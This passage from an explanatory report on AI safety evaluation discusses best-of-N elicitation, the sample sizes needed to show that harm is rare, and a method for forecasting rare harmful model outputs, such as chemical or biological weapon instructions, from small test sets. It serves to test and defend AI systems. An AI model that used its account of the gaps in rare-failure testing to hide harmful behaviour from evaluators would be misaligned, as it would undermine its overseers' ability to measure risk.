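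METR's review treats best-of-N as one way to bring out a model's full ability, which is appropriate when the aim is to avoid underestimating what the model can do. In a safety claim, the same procedure may cause the harm, so evaluators need to test it with the scoring program that the deployed system will use.

Showing that harm is rare also takes more tests than showing that a model can do a task. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each setting. One success in five runs proves that a model can do the task, but if all five runs are harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. METR suggests measuring very high reliability in "nines" (99.9% is three nines). Each additional nine requires about ten times as many harmless tests.

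For misuse such as a cyberattack, a curve of successful attacks against compute also estimates the risk if the attacker can tell when an attack works. The curve is less useful for accidental harm, since a model may reveal private addresses even if it can rarely write a working attack. Another model may be able to write one but refuse in nearly every ordinary conversation.

An agent may also behave differently if it knows its budget. METR points out that people plan differently for a day of work than for a week, and recommends telling agents their budget. It is unclear how large this effect is, but it means the first hour of a long run may not be good evidence about a run limited to an hour from the start.

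### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Testing every budget directly takes a lot of compute, so AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for harmful behavior, aiming to predict the worst response to tens of thousands of requests after testing only a few hundred.

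For each request, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behavior. A request with a probability of one in a million would almost always look safe in an ordinary test, but its probability still contains information about how dangerous other requests might be.

They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of requests. Here is an example with invented numbers, where each tenfold increase halves the logarithm:

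| Requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these requests once each would probably see no harm, but the forecast would predict a serious problem at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four 2024-era language models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

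The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to transformed probabilities from all the test requests, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. This takes a single pass, even if the text is so rare that random sampling would never produce it. The calculation therefore avoids the 3/h rule but misses other wordings that are just as harmful. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled responses repeatedly and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

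These forecasts covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments too, but they could not check this. They drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Because each forecast depends on only ten probabilities, a different test set can change it considerably.

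The method predicts what happens with more requests, whereas N counts the drafts for a single request. If the method forecasts that a single draft for the worst request will be harmful with probability p, best-of-N returns a harmful reply to that request with probability at most N × p. With p = 0.0001 and N = 100, this limit is 1%. But if the forecast is ten times too low, the limit is 10%, and the developer would have approved ten times as many drafts as a 1% limit allows.
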